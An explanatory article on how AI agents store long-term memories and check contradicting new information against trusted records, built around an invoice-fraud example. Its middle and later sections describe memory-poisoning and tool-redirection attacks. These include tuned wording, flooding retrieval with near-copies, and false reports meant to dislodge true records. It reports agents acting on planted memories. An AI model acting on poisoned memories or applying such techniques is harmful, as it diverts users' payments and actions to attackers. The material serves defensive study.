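# Checking new information against trusted memories in AI systems

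## How AI agents store memories, and how false ones get in

An AI agent is a program built around a large language model, a system that has learned from text to produce text. The agent can also take actions, such as reading email, searching files, filling in forms and sending payments. The model by itself keeps nothing from one session to the next, so developers give many agents a memory store, a set of records that the agent saves outside the model and reads in later sessions. The records may be a user's preferences, facts about customers and suppliers, or notes on how an earlier task went.

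When new information contradicts a stored memory, an AI agent has to decide which to act on. If it always accepts the new information, anyone who can get a message to it can rewrite its records, but if it never does, the records go out of date. Some designs treat certain memories as trusted and check new information against them. How well this can work depends first on how memories get into the store.

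### What a memory store is

An agent draws on information from three places. The model's weights, the numbers that training sets, hold general knowledge, such as what an invoice is. The context window holds the text of the current session: the instructions, the conversation and any document the agent has just opened. The memory store keeps records between sessions. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that a bigger context window is no substitute for this store, because the window's contents do not carry over to later sessions by themselves. Correcting an error in the weights usually takes more training. An error in the context window disappears when the session ends, but an error in the memory store stays until someone deletes or replaces the record.

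Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a preprint that compares five memory systems, write the working cycle as two functions. Before session *t* begins, a retrieval function ρ searches the store for records that bear on the user's request *x*, and the agent receives them together with the request:

c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)

Here M_{t−1} is the store as the previous session left it and c_t is what comes back. The agent then does its work. Once the session is over, an update function U combines the old store with the transcript τ of the session to produce the new one:

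M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

Much of the difference between products is in U and ρ. One system stores whole session notes, another uses a model to extract individual facts, and a third builds a graph of entities and relations.

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its invoices. In March, the agent handles a supplier's first invoice, and the update step writes a record that the supplier's bank account ends in 4471. In April, a second invoice arrives, retrieval returns the record, and the agent pays account 4471. The record has passed through writing, retrieval and action without anyone looking up the account again. Lin and colleagues add further phases because a system also stores and compresses its records, may share them with other agents, and should be able to forget them or roll them back.

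### The supplier's new account

In May the agent reads an email from someone writing as the supplier, who gives a new account ending in 9026 for all future payments. Suppliers do change banks, but fraudsters also send this kind of email. The honest and fraudulent versions can match word for word, so the agent can't tell them apart by reading carefully. Evidence from outside the text could distinguish them, either the email's provenance (who sent it and through which channel) or confirmation from someone else.

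The statement "the account now ends in 9026" is a claim, meaning one statement extracted from new input that is a candidate for storage. The record of account 4471 is an anchor if the system trusts it enough to test new claims against it. The system can then go wrong in two ways:

- **False acceptance** is letting a false claim replace or outweigh a true memory. The email was fraud, the system made 9026 the current account, and the next payment goes to a thief.
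- **False rejection** is refusing a true claim because it contradicts an outdated or mistaken memory. The supplier really had moved banks, the system held on to 4471, and the payment bounces or lands in an account that the supplier no longer uses.

A system that refuses every change to its memories blocks every false change, but it also blocks every genuine correction. A figure for blocked attacks therefore means little without a figure for the genuine corrections lost.

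Memory poisoning means planting false or malicious content in a memory store so that it affects later behaviour. It grew out of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and the agent follows them while it works. Prompt injection requires the hostile text to be present each time, but Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that poisoning needs only one successful write.

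Filters designed to stop prompt injection work poorly against memory poisoning. Dash and colleagues tested four of them on poisoning attempts. The strongest caught 84% of the attempts with telltale signs such as explicit commands, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts, past experience or routine work. Adapting it to memory poisoning did not help with this second group, which would include a plain, well-written notice of a new bank account.

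### Four channels, and what comes through them

Dash and colleagues identify four ways an agent writes to long-term memory. In the most direct, the agent reads an explicit instruction to remember something and stores it as worded. In the second, the developer gives the agent a standing instruction to save whatever seems relevant, and the model judges what qualifies. In the third, the model summarizes the conversation when the context window fills up or the session ends, and the summary is stored. In the fourth, the agent writes up a finished task as a reusable procedure.

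The supplier's email could enter memory in any of these ways. It might include a request to update the agent's records, or the agent might save it because it looks relevant. A summary might keep the number but omit that it came from an outside email, which security researchers call laundering. Or the agent might pay 9026 once and save the payment as the way to pay this supplier.

To measure the danger, Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 synthetic test cases, and ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes. They report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce the attacker's intended result, as each study defines it. In MPBench, an attempt succeeds if the content reaches the memory store, even if it never affects a later session. By that measure, 34% of attempts succeeded on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes. Of the entries that were stored, 17% influenced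 a later session on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to Hermes saving more freely and loading its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw consults its memory only when the agent runs a search.

Of the attacks they tried, the one most like the supplier's email is a fabricated fact that contains no instruction. OpenClaw stored such facts in 8% of attempts, and 6% of those stored later affected its behaviour. For Hermes, the figures were 65% and 42%. Overall, the attack affected behaviour in about one attempt in 200 on OpenClaw and more than one in four on Hermes. Both agents ran only on GPT-OSS-120B, and in some domains, including email, the researchers gave the agent the hostile text in a block labelled as untrusted instead of letting the agent fetch it. The rates could differ under other conditions, so the contrast between the two designs is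 more useful than the exact figures.

Yang and colleagues placed one malicious instruction in the result of one tool call, let the agent carry on with ordinary tasks, and checked whether the instruction was stored, retrieved and acted on. Four of the five memory systems stored some version of it in nearly every run. The fifth, Mem0, which uses a model to extract facts, did so in 61%. Retrieval filtered out much more, returning the instruction in 33% to 90% of later tasks. In one banking run, a system called Graphiti had stored the text word for word, but the facts its search returned left it out. Even when the instruction was retrieved, the agent acted on it only about a quarter of the time, and less often with Mem0.

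Those attacks were untuned. When Yang and colleagues had a second model refine the wording against each memory system, the share of later tasks affected rose for all five systems, and for Letta it rose from 15% to 46%. They also found that poisoned records lead to more poisoned records, because an agent that has acted on one writes up what it did, and the write-up is stored too. With the untuned attacks, 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved poisoned records retrieved copies made this way, so deleting the original record would not have removed all the poison from memory.

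The best-known success rates for memory attacks are those of MINJA, a 2025 attack in which an ordinary user of a shared agent plants records in its memory just by sending it queries. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, give its reported rates as over 95% for injection and over 70% for attack success on most datasets. They call MINJA's test conditions idealised because the store held little before the attack began. In their own test, they used an agent that answers questions about hospital records, and the attack aimed to make it return one patient's data in place of another's. With an empty store, the attack succeeded in 62% of runs on GPT-4o-mini. When the store already held six legitimate records, two of them about the patient in question, the success rate fell to 6.67%. On a small Llama model, it fell from 53% to zero.

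The six records had a large effect, but the experiment covers one pair of patients and two small, ageing models. The agent also picked its memories by how closely their spelling matched the query, which favours records naming the right patient. *MemoryDojo* reports a broader test on a 2026 model. When the store already held about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, the share of later tasks affected by the attack fell to between zero and 5% on every system, though the attacker still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs on one system, Memora. True records already in the store therefore protect an agent as long as retrieval happens to return them instead of the false one, and anchor designs try to make that protection deliberate.

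### Overwritten facts and redirected tools

Poisoning can corrupt a stored fact, for example by changing the supplier's account from 4471 to 9026. It can also leave every fact intact and change what the agent does with them. Suppose the store gains a note that the user prefers a certain payment tool, or wants payments to go out before the audit check. The money is then just as much at risk, even though the supplier's account is still correctly recorded as 4471.

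In their preprint *From Storage to Steering*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call this second kind a memory control-flow attack, where control flow means the sequence of tools an agent uses. They took 36 real tools from each of two developer frameworks, LangChain and LlamaIndex, and made a safe and a risky variant of each tool. They then planted a preference in memory, cleared the conversation, and gave the agent a harmless task. The three models tested, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the wrong tool in 97.2% to 100% of trials. Attempts to change the order of steps, such as putting a transfer before its audit, worked in 52.8% to 69.4% of trials. With no planted memory, or with a harmless one, the rate was zero.

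The agent's default instructions favoured the attacker by telling the agent to put stored preferences above its general guidelines. Removing that instruction made little difference, however, and the attack's success rate stayed at 94.4% or above. Adding 100 harmless records to the store also had little effect, leaving the rate at 91.7% or higher. This seems at odds with the hospital result, most likely because the hospital records competed with the poisoned one for a handful of retrieval places, while a preference about a tool has few competitors when the task calls for that tool. Summarising the conversation before storage did help, since the planted preference then survived in only 61% to 64% of cases, although it worked every time it survived.

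After the agent used the wrong tool, Xu and colleagues also tried adding a written correction to the conversation before moving on to further tasks. In 100% of trials, across all three models and both frameworks, the agent used the wrong tool again as soon as a later task triggered retrieval of the stored preference. The correction had gone into the context window but had not changed the stored record. For a correction to last, the system has to delete the record or supersede it by making a new value current and keeping the old one as history.

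They also tested one defence, which keeps the developer's rules and the user's preferences in separate stores and tells the model that the rules take priority. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of wrong tool choices fell to 2.8% on LangChain but only to 58.3% on LlamaIndex. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate on LlamaIndex stayed at 100%. The models had both the rule and the conflicting preference in their context but sometimes followed the preference.

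Redirection is also harder to catch with an anchor, because a claim that the user likes a particular payment tool may not contradict anything on file. A claim that the account is 9026 does contradict a record that it is 4471, and that contradiction can trigger a check.

### Poisoning outside demonstrations

Most of what is publicly known about memory poisoning comes from researchers' own attacks on AI systems. According to IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?*, the security company Forcepoint showed that hidden text on a web page could lead a travel assistant to store a fake provider and recommend it later. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) describes a laboratory attack in which a single email plants a false record, in one case a higher limit on the user's payments. The tests began with the email already in the inbox, so they do not show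 whether a mail filter would have stopped it. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026) reports that a Cisco researcher found a way to compromise the memory of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and that the flaw was disclosed and has since been fixed.

In November 2026, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, told IT Pro in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning broadly. A related case had surfaced the month before. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) reports that the vendor Forever Security found a malicious instruction file for a coding agent on a customer's computer. The agent had not written the file as a memory, but such agents read and follow files of this type.

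The clearest evidence from ordinary use concerns advertising. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in web links, such as those behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Each was written to make the reader's assistant remember the company, typically as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and some focused on health or financial advice. Microsoft counted attempts, whose success varied by assistant and over time.

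## How a system detects that new information contradicts a memory

The May email about account 9026 doesn't mention account 4471, so the agent can find the conflict only by comparing the email with its records. A typical check has four steps. The system extracts a claim from the new text, matches it to a slot or to similar memories, compares the two, and classifies the result as a restatement, an addition, a change over time or a contradiction. A slot is one property of one entity that can hold a single current value, such as this supplier's bank account. A mistake in an early step can leave the system with nothing to compare later.

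### Extracting the claim

A language model first reads the email and reduces it to short statements. Many systems store these as triples of subject, predicate and object. The March record would be (supplier, bank account, 4471) and the new claim would be (supplier, bank account, 9026). A careful extraction also includes the date the change takes effect, any conditions on it, and the claim's source, which here is an outside email.

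Models sometimes change the meaning of text when they shorten it. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, give an example from HaluMem, a benchmark for agent memory. A woman in a conversation hoped to found a sports academy and, separately, had supportive friends and contacts. The model recorded that she was building the academy with their support. Similarly, a model could shorten a supplier's "we are planning to change banks" to "the supplier has changed banks", and the system would then detect a contradiction that the supplier never stated.

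Extraction can also lose facts. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) tested a model-based extractor on 30 facts about a software project, and an answering model could recover 97% of them from what the extractor stored. Singh treats the 3% loss as a minimum because the answering model was given every stored fact. In ordinary use, a search could miss a fact that the extractor had filed in the wrong place.

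### Matching the claim to a record

The system now has to find the record of account 4471. One way is to give every slot a key, such as "supplier + bank account", and look for a stored record with the same key. Deng and Sinchaisri (2026) tested the effect of such keys in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, using synthetic message histories in which facts such as meeting times changed. They checked which memories would go into a model's prompt for each of 1,200 queries. When the store ignored keys, 70.3% of the prompts contained an outdated value, usually next to the current one, compared with none when the keys were correct. The researchers deliberately revised 80% of the facts, so the gap would be smaller in a store where most facts never change.

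They then introduced two kinds of error into the keys. In a missed merge, two versions of the same fact get different keys, so both stay marked as current. With 20% missed merges, 37% of prompts contained an outdated value. In a false merge, a claim is stored in the wrong slot, where it can replace a true value. With 20% false merges, the current value was missing for 22.5% of queries.

In the supplier example, a missed merge happens if the system files 4471 under "bank account" and 9026 under "payment details". It then treats 9026 as an addition and never compares it with the anchor. An attacker could try to cause this through the wording of the email. A false merge happens if the email comes from a different supplier with a similar name and its account number replaces 4471.

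Using a language model to assign the keys only partly solves the problem. Deng and Sinchaisri tested four models on paraphrased versions of their messages. All four recognised more than 98% of the revisions, but they occasionally merged separate slots, so the resulting prompts were worse than those produced with a simple rule that recognised fewer revisions. The models were also given a list of possible slots in these tests. On LongMemEval, a public benchmark of long conversations without such a list, the models matched at most 6.2% of the revisions that belonged together. Keys therefore suit a supplier database with fixed fields much better than open conversation.

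### Comparing the two

Once the system has both triples under one key, it can compare their values exactly. Wang (2026), in *TOKI*, gives a precise condition. Two facts *f*₁ and *f*₂ contradict each other when they have the same subject *s* and predicate *p*, different objects *o*, and overlapping periods of validity *V*:

s₁ = s₂, p₁ = p₂, o₁ ≠ o₂, and V₁ ∩ V₂ ≠ ∅

This test takes little compute and always gives the same answer for the same input. It works only for slots that hold one value at a time, since a supplier can have two phone numbers without contradiction. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a server that skips the test for any predicate it does not treat as single-valued. The server also runs the test after saving the new record, so the old and new values can both be active for a short time. A payment agent reading the store then could retrieve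 the unchecked account.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents*, use a language model for the comparison. Before their system, MOSAIC, saves a new item, it retrieves the stored items closest in meaning using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings near each other. A language model then judges whether the new item contradicts any of them in numbers, meaning or logic. If it does, MOSAIC updates the old item, rejects the new one or flags both for a person, depending on which has stronger evidence. This method needs no list of slots, so it could connect "payment details" with "bank account".

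To test the check, Zhao and colleagues planted 50 errors in clinical guidelines on high blood pressure, such as a wrong target pressure or a drug rule that conflicted with another rule. MOSAIC detected 33 of them, while six other memory systems each detected between one and seven. Those systems ran on GPT-4o and MOSAIC on a newer model, so the design alone may not explain the gap. The researchers do not report how many correct statements MOSAIC flagged by mistake.

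They attribute about 60% of the misses to statements that lay too far apart for the neighbour search to pair, and the rest to wrong numbers that still looked plausible. These shares are rough, because by their own count only 5 of the 17 missed errors were numerical, which is about 29%, not 40%. The search problem matters for anchors. If account 4471 is not among the retrieved neighbours, the model never compares it with 9026, however good its judgement. An attacker who filled the store with near-copies of the false claim might push the anchor out of the search results.

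A third method scores how unexpected the new value is. Singh's memory system, Nous, keeps a probability for each possible value of a slot and calculates the surprise *S* of a new observation in bits:

S = −log₂ p(value)

Suppose Nous gives 4471 a probability of 0.99 and 9026 a probability of 0.01. An invoice that repeats 4471 scores about 0.01 bits. The email with 9026 scores −log₂(0.01), or about 6.6 bits. A high score like this could trigger a closer check.

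Surprise measures how unexpected a value is, not whether it is false. Nous gives any value it has not seen before a small starting probability, so a real new account and a thief's account get the same high score. A false claim that repeats a false memory scores close to zero. The score also says nothing about how far the system should change its mind, which Nous works out separately with Bayes' rule. If it assumes that each observation is right 99% of the time, the probability of 9026 after one email becomes:

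(0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.5

A single email has raised the probability that the new account is correct from 1% to 50%, and a second identical email would raise it to 99%. These results depend heavily on the assumed reliability of 99%. Singh instead had a model estimate reliability from each statement's wording, but it gave false statements written in a confident tone an average score of 0.96 out of 1. The sender of a false email could therefore get a high score by sounding confident.

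### A change in the world or a mistake in the record

Finding that 9026 differs from 4471 does not settle what kind of difference it is. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), a survey of agent memory, points out that an apparent conflict may come from a real change, an unreliable observation or a fact that holds only in a particular context. The supplier could send any of these messages:

| Message from the supplier | Classification | What the system does if it accepts the message |
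|---|---|---|
| "Please keep using the account ending in 4471." | Restatement | Keeps 4471 and records the confirmation |
| "Our new contact for invoices is Ms Okafor." | Addition | Fills another slot |
| "Pay invoices in dollars to the account ending in 9026." | Addition that applies under a condition | Keeps both accounts, each with its currency |
| "From 1 May, our account ends in 9026." | Change over time | Makes 9026 current and keeps 4471 as the earlier account |
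| "Our March invoice had a misprint. The account has always ended in 9026." | Contradiction | Makes 9026 current and marks 4471 as wrong |

A rule that always keeps the newest value would mishandle some of these cases. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, warns against applying such a rule to all changes, corrections and facts that hold in different contexts. In the dollar example, a system following the rule would send payments in every currency to 9026. *MoM* (2026) describes a memory system with separate operations for superseding a value, marking it as wrong and recording an unresolved alternative. The system keeps each displaced value and its provenance, so it could restore 4471 if the email turned out to be fraud. The benchmark *MemConflict* (2026) also scores the cases separately. A system has to put the old and new values in the right order for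 a change over time, and recover the condition for a conditional fact.

The last two rows of the table match a distinction from belief-revision theory, the branch of logic that studies how a set of beliefs should change when new information arrives. Katsuno and Mendelzon described it in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992). An update changes beliefs to reflect a change in the world, while a revision adds to or corrects beliefs about a world that has stayed the same.

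Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, shows why the difference between revision and update matters. Someone believes that the lights in rooms A and B are either both on or both off. If a camera then shows that the light in B is on, and nobody has entered either room, the person should revise their beliefs and conclude that the light in A is on too. If instead a robot has entered B, and its motion would have turned on the light there if it was off, the person should update their beliefs, and the light in A could still be on or off.

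The supplier's next payment should go to 9026 under both readings, but they differ on whether April's payment to 4471 was correct. If the supplier changed banks on 1 May, it was. If the March invoice had a misprint, the payment went to the wrong account and someone has to recover it. The agent might also need to recheck everything else it learned from that invoice.

A detector needs two kinds of date to tell these cases apart. Valid time is the period in which a fact holds in the world, and system time is the period in which the store holds it as a record. Both messages arrive in May, but their valid times differ. If 9026 applies from 1 May, the system can end the validity of 4471 on that day, so the two periods no longer overlap. If 9026 has applied since March, the two periods still overlap, and one of the records must be wrong.

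Dates also help a system handle messages that arrive out of order. When Deng and Sinchaisri delivered 30% of their fact histories in the wrong order, the share of prompts that contained the current value and no outdated value or value belonging to another person fell by 13 percentage points. Sorting the facts by the time stated in the messages reversed the loss. But memory systems do not always preserve those dates. Liu and Zhao followed records through repeated rewriting and found that the share with altered timing rose from 8.4% at first extraction to 69.7% by the fourth round with one model, and from 7.0% to 91.1% with another. Other conditions also varied between rounds, so rewriting may not account for the whole rise.

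Dates also cannot show that a claim is true, because a fraudster can write "from 1 May" as easily as the supplier can. Belief-revision theory describes how to absorb the new account number but not how to decide whether to believe it. Bonanno notes that people usually interpret both update and revision as responses to entirely reliable information, and the standard axioms for both require the resulting beliefs to include the new statement. Logicians also disagree about how different the two operations are. Bonanno finds their formal structures very similar, and *A Knowledge Based Framework for Belief Change Part II* (1994) reports that Katsuno and Mendelzon's version of update needs strong assumptions that may limit its use in AI.

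### Conflicts that nobody states

All the methods so far look for a new claim that clashes with an old record. But sometimes a new fact makes an old record invalid without mentioning it. Suppose the agent reads that the supplier's bank has closed. The news contains no account number, so an exact comparison of account slots finds nothing, even though account 4471 can no longer receive payments.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, call this an implicit conflict and define it by two conditions. The new message *m*ₙ, together with general knowledge *K*, has to rule out the old value *v*ₒ of some attribute *a*:

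mₙ ⊨_K ¬vₒ(a)

New information can conflict with a memory that no later message has explicitly withdrawn. Some of these conflicts concern a single attribute, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In others, a change to one attribute affects another. For example, if a user who cycles to work breaks a leg, the old memory about commuting no longer applies.

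The STALE benchmark contains 400 such scenarios. Language models generated the pairs of messages, human experts reviewed and edited them, and the researchers buried each pair in a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. They tested each system with three questions per scenario. In the cycling scenario, they first asked directly whether the user still cycles to work. They also asked for a maintenance plan for the bike that the user supposedly rides every day. Finally, they asked for a commuting plan for the week without mentioning the bike or the injury. A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders in 95.8% of cases.

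The best model in the comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, while GPT-5.4 answered 15.7%. These models date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better. Gemini did much worse when a question took the old fact for granted, as a request to "pay the supplier's usual account" does, than when it asked directly whether the fact still held. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 30% for conflicts within one attribute, and from 69% to 14% for conflicts that spread from one attribute to another.

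Chao and colleagues also examined LightMem, which scored 17.8%, the best result among the existing memory systems they tested. When new evidence arrived, LightMem's search found the matching old evidence 60.5% of the time, but the system marked only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update. These rates imply that roughly one conflict in fifty led to a change. LightMem usually retrieved the old statement but did not detect that the new one contradicted it, whereas many failures in MOSAIC's test occurred because the search never brought the two statements together.

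The paper's prototype, CUPMEM, searches more widely when new information comes in. It collects old memories from the slot that changed, from other slots the change might affect, and from a general search of the store. A language model then labels each memory KEEP, STALE, REPLACE or UNKNOWN. After news of the bank closure, the label for account 4471 should be UNKNOWN, since nobody has supplied a new number. When the agent later answers a question, it can treat only active memories as current facts.

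CUPMEM scored 68.0% with GPT-4o-mini as its language model. The same model scored 8.7% when it worked directly from the chat histories, which the researchers had shortened to fit its context window. CUPMEM was much better at rejecting false assumptions than at adjusting its advice unprompted, which it did correctly for 32% of conflicts within one attribute and 43% of conflicts that spread to others. Every scenario in the benchmark contains a real conflict, so the score does not measure how often CUPMEM would discard a memory that was still valid.

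That gap matters for a system that relies on anchors. If the system checked only the account slot, it would keep paying 4471 after the bank had closed. CUPMEM's wider search could prevent this, but it would also let an attacker remove a true anchor by falsely reporting that the bank had closed, without proposing a new account. If the system then stopped payments until someone supplied a number, the attack would only delay them. If it accepted the next number it received, the attacker could redirect the payments by sending a second email with their own account number.

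### Checking a memory before it becomes an anchor

An anchor can also be wrong because the system recorded it incorrectly. Liu and Zhao tested whether a language model can catch such mistakes before a record enters the store. They took 400 records that memory systems had written from two sets of benchmark conversations. The earlier conversation supported 313 of these records and did not support 78, and the remaining nine were not settled. Models did most of this labelling, and human reviewers agreed with 96% of the labels in a sample.

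Three open models then acted as verifiers under three conditions. In one, the verifier read only the passages that the memory system had cited as evidence. In another, it also received up to 12 further passages from earlier in the conversation. In the most demanding version, it had those extra passages and also checked the parts of the record and the links between them. The table gives the share of the 78 unsupported records that each verifier let through:

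| Verifier | Cited passages only | With wider history | With wider history and detailed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.6% | 80.8% | 76.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 66.7% | 76.9% | 59.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 83.3% | 89.7% | 88.5% |

Qwen improved by six records, which could be due to chance. Adding only the extra passages worsened results for Gemma and Llama. But the passages helped all three verifiers keep good records with incomplete citations, and Gemma's acceptance rate for these rose from 58.0% to 95.5%.

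The verifiers struggled most when each part of a record was plausible but the connection between the parts was not. In a separate test with constructed examples, each record joined facts from different passages in a way the conversation did not justify. Qwen caught only 8.6% of these records when it judged each one as a whole and 11.4% when it checked the parts. A record that combined one supplier's name with another's account number would be such an error. If that record became an anchor, the system would test the supplier's correct account number against it and might reject the correct number.

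Stricter checking also led some verifiers to reject valid records. When Liu and Zhao asked the verifiers to confirm four additional true details for these records, Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's barely changed. A developer who adds checks to keep out false anchors could therefore end up with few anchors, depending on the model.

Even a perfect verifier of this sort would show only that a record follows from what the agent has read. For example, the record "the supplier emailed to say that its account now ends in 9026" would pass whether the supplier or a thief had sent the email.

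## Letting the newest information win

Last-write-wins is the simplest rule for settling a contradiction. The most recent claim becomes the current value, so the agent makes 9026 the supplier's account as soon as it reads the May email. That looks reckless for payments, but there are good reasons to use the rule for ordinary memories, which make up most of what an agent remembers.

### The case for recency

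People move house, change jobs and drop old habits, and they often mention the change only once, in passing. Qin and Lu (2026), who introduce the MoM design in *Memory of Memory*, describe a runner who tells an assistant that their best 5 km time is 27:12. Months later, the runner mentions a new best of 25:50. A search for the runner's personal best tends to return the older message, because its wording is closer to the question. An assistant that preferred the older value would be wrong about almost everything that changes, and its user might not find out why. *Operative Contexts* uses the term "silent contextual misalignment" for cases in which outdated or otherwise unsuitable information guides an agent's actions while staying hidden.

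Most contradictions in ordinary use also seem to reflect real changes. Qin and Lu say that in natural message streams, their system can simply accept almost every fact and rarely needs to mark an old value as wrong or leave a conflict unresolved. Those streams come from benchmarks, so this is only indirect evidence about real users.

Language models do not reliably use the newest value without support from the rest of the system. Qin and Lu gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, a stream of 455 facts in which later ones silently replaced earlier ones. Although the whole stream fitted into its context window, the model gave the outdated value for 79.7% of the replaced facts they checked. That share fell to 37.5% when the model searched a store of separate facts instead, and to 6.3% when each fact also had a number showing its order of arrival.

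Repeated changes make the difference larger. In a simulated household, Qin and Lu moved an object up to eight times and then asked where it was. A system that replaced the location as each message arrived was always right. When a system instead stored the messages and left the model to work out their order, accuracy fell from 100% after one move to 25% after eight, even though the search had found nearly all the relevant messages. In both tests the latest message was correct by design, so the results measure how well a system follows the rule, not how well the rule works when messages are false.

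### The success postulate

Belief-revision theory builds the same preference for new information into its axioms. Its best-known version, AGM, takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, list its three operations. Expansion adds a belief, contraction removes one, and revision adds a belief while removing whatever conflicts with it. If *K* is the agent's set of beliefs and *K* \* *A* is the result of revising it by a claim *A*, the success postulate is:

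A ∈ K \* A

One postulate of belief revision requires an agent to believe the new claim after revising its beliefs. Other postulates keep the change small. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* summarises them this way: an agent should keep all its old beliefs when the new one is consistent with them.

An equation known as the Levi identity breaks revision into two steps, where ÷ stands for contraction and + for expansion:

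K \* A = (K ÷ ¬A) + A

The agent first gives up enough of its beliefs that the rest no longer imply *A* is false, and then adds *A*. Suppose it believes that the supplier's account is 4471 and that the supplier has only one account. To accept the new claim that the account is 9026, it has to drop at least one of those beliefs. AGM lets the agent choose which to drop by ranking its beliefs by how reluctant it is to lose them, an ordering called entrenchment. The ranking doesn't affect whether the agent accepts the new claim, so it ends up believing 9026 however firmly it believed 4471.

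Letting the newest information win makes sense when the input is trustworthy. *Dynamics of Belief* (2015) describes revision as a way to improve beliefs with "more reliable pieces of evidence". A clerk who has phoned the supplier on a known number and heard the new account details has such evidence, and only needs to work out what else in the records must change. But an agent that has just opened an email lacks this evidence, and AGM does not protect it from a false claim.

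Park (2026), in *Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents*, applies AGM-style revision to a memory system called Kumiho. Each item in Kumiho, such as the supplier's account, has a series of versions that nobody can edit once the system has written them. A movable tag marks one version as current. When the May email arrives, revision takes three steps:

1. The system writes a new version containing 9026.
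2. It links the new version to the old one with an edge labelled "supersedes".
3. It moves the "current" tag to the new version.

The agent's beliefs are the contents of the tagged versions. Park's proof of the success postulate is therefore short. The new version contains the claim and the tag points to that version, so the claim is among the beliefs. The proof doesn't depend on the claim being true, so it applies equally to a false one, such as a thief's account number. Kumiho also satisfied the claimed postulates in all 49 of Park's automated test scenarios, which is evidence that the software follows its specification. That specification includes adding any claim accepted as a revision to the agent's beliefs.

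Discussing how a system might rank beliefs, Park objects that recency "overvalues new beliefs regardless of evidential quality". Park suggests that a user's latest stated preference should take priority, while the priority of a factual belief, such as which port a server uses, should depend on how much evidence supports it. A supplier's bank account is a factual belief under this distinction. Kumiho does not yet have a formal ordering of this kind.

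### Overwriting and versioning

Once 9026 is current, the system still has to do something with 4471. If it overwrites 4471 and the email was fraudulent, the store loses both the right number and any record of the change. Versioning instead marks the old value as no longer current and keeps it. The newest claim still wins, but accepting a false one doesn't erase the correct value. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) lists several recent designs that work this way, including APEX-MEM, which only adds to its storage, and TOKI, which keeps overridden facts in audit records.

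Kumiho can show which version was current on any past date, and an operator can undo a change by moving the tag back. Adding a withdrawn claim again does not undo its withdrawal. Here Park departs from AGM, whose recovery postulate requires an agent that gives up a belief and then readopts it to regain everything it believed before. Suppose one version of the supplier's record holds the account number, the contact's name and the payment terms. Withdrawing the number withdraws that whole version, and adding the number again creates a version that contains only the number. The name and terms come back only if someone moves the tag to the earlier version, and the tag's history records that move.

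Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025), in *Zep*, introduced a memory service built on a graph of facts that change over time. Its engine is Graphiti. According to *post-graph-rag* (2026), Zep invalidates a stored fact when a language model judges that a new one contradicts it. The company's own account, *Defending Agent Memory Against Poisoning*, explains that every fact carries four timestamps. Two cover its valid time, and two show when Zep learned of its start and end. If the first invoice is dated 3 March, and an email of 10 May gives a new account "from 1 May", the records look like this:

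| Account | True from | True until | Start recorded | End recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4471 | 3 March | 1 May | 3 March | 10 May |
| 9026 | 1 May | – | 10 May | – |

An auditor looking into a payment made on 5 May can recover both the account Zep now lists as correct for that day, 9026, and the one the agent had on file at the time, 4471. The sender of an email can influence the first two dates, because Zep reads them from the text, but nothing in the text can change the other two, so the record still shows when a backdated claim arrived. Zep acknowledges that a false claim displaces the true fact in current results until someone repairs it. To restore 4471, someone has to edit the record's dates, because deleting the email does not bring it back.

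*WorldDB* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a system in which the type of link between two records determines what happens to them. A "supersedes" link ends the old value's validity on the date the new value takes effect. A "contradicts" link keeps both values and shows the conflict to anyone who searches. Ordinary searches hide superseded values, but a reader can choose to include them or look up which values were valid on a given date. Each record's identifier is a hash, a code computed from its contents, so a reader can check that nobody has altered the old text. The hash does not cover the validity dates, so this check would not reveal a change to them.

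Ganesan reports that WorldDB scores 98.72% on LongMemEval questions that ask for a value after it has changed, compared with published scores of 97.43% for Hydra DB and 83.3% for Zep. Qin and Lu count 78 such questions in the benchmark, so the gap between the top two is a single question. The three systems also used different language models to write their answers. Ganesan tested on a variant of the benchmark that, according to Qin and Lu, includes only the sessions containing the evidence, about two per question. The ranking is therefore not very informative, and none of these questions tests what happens when the newest statement is false.

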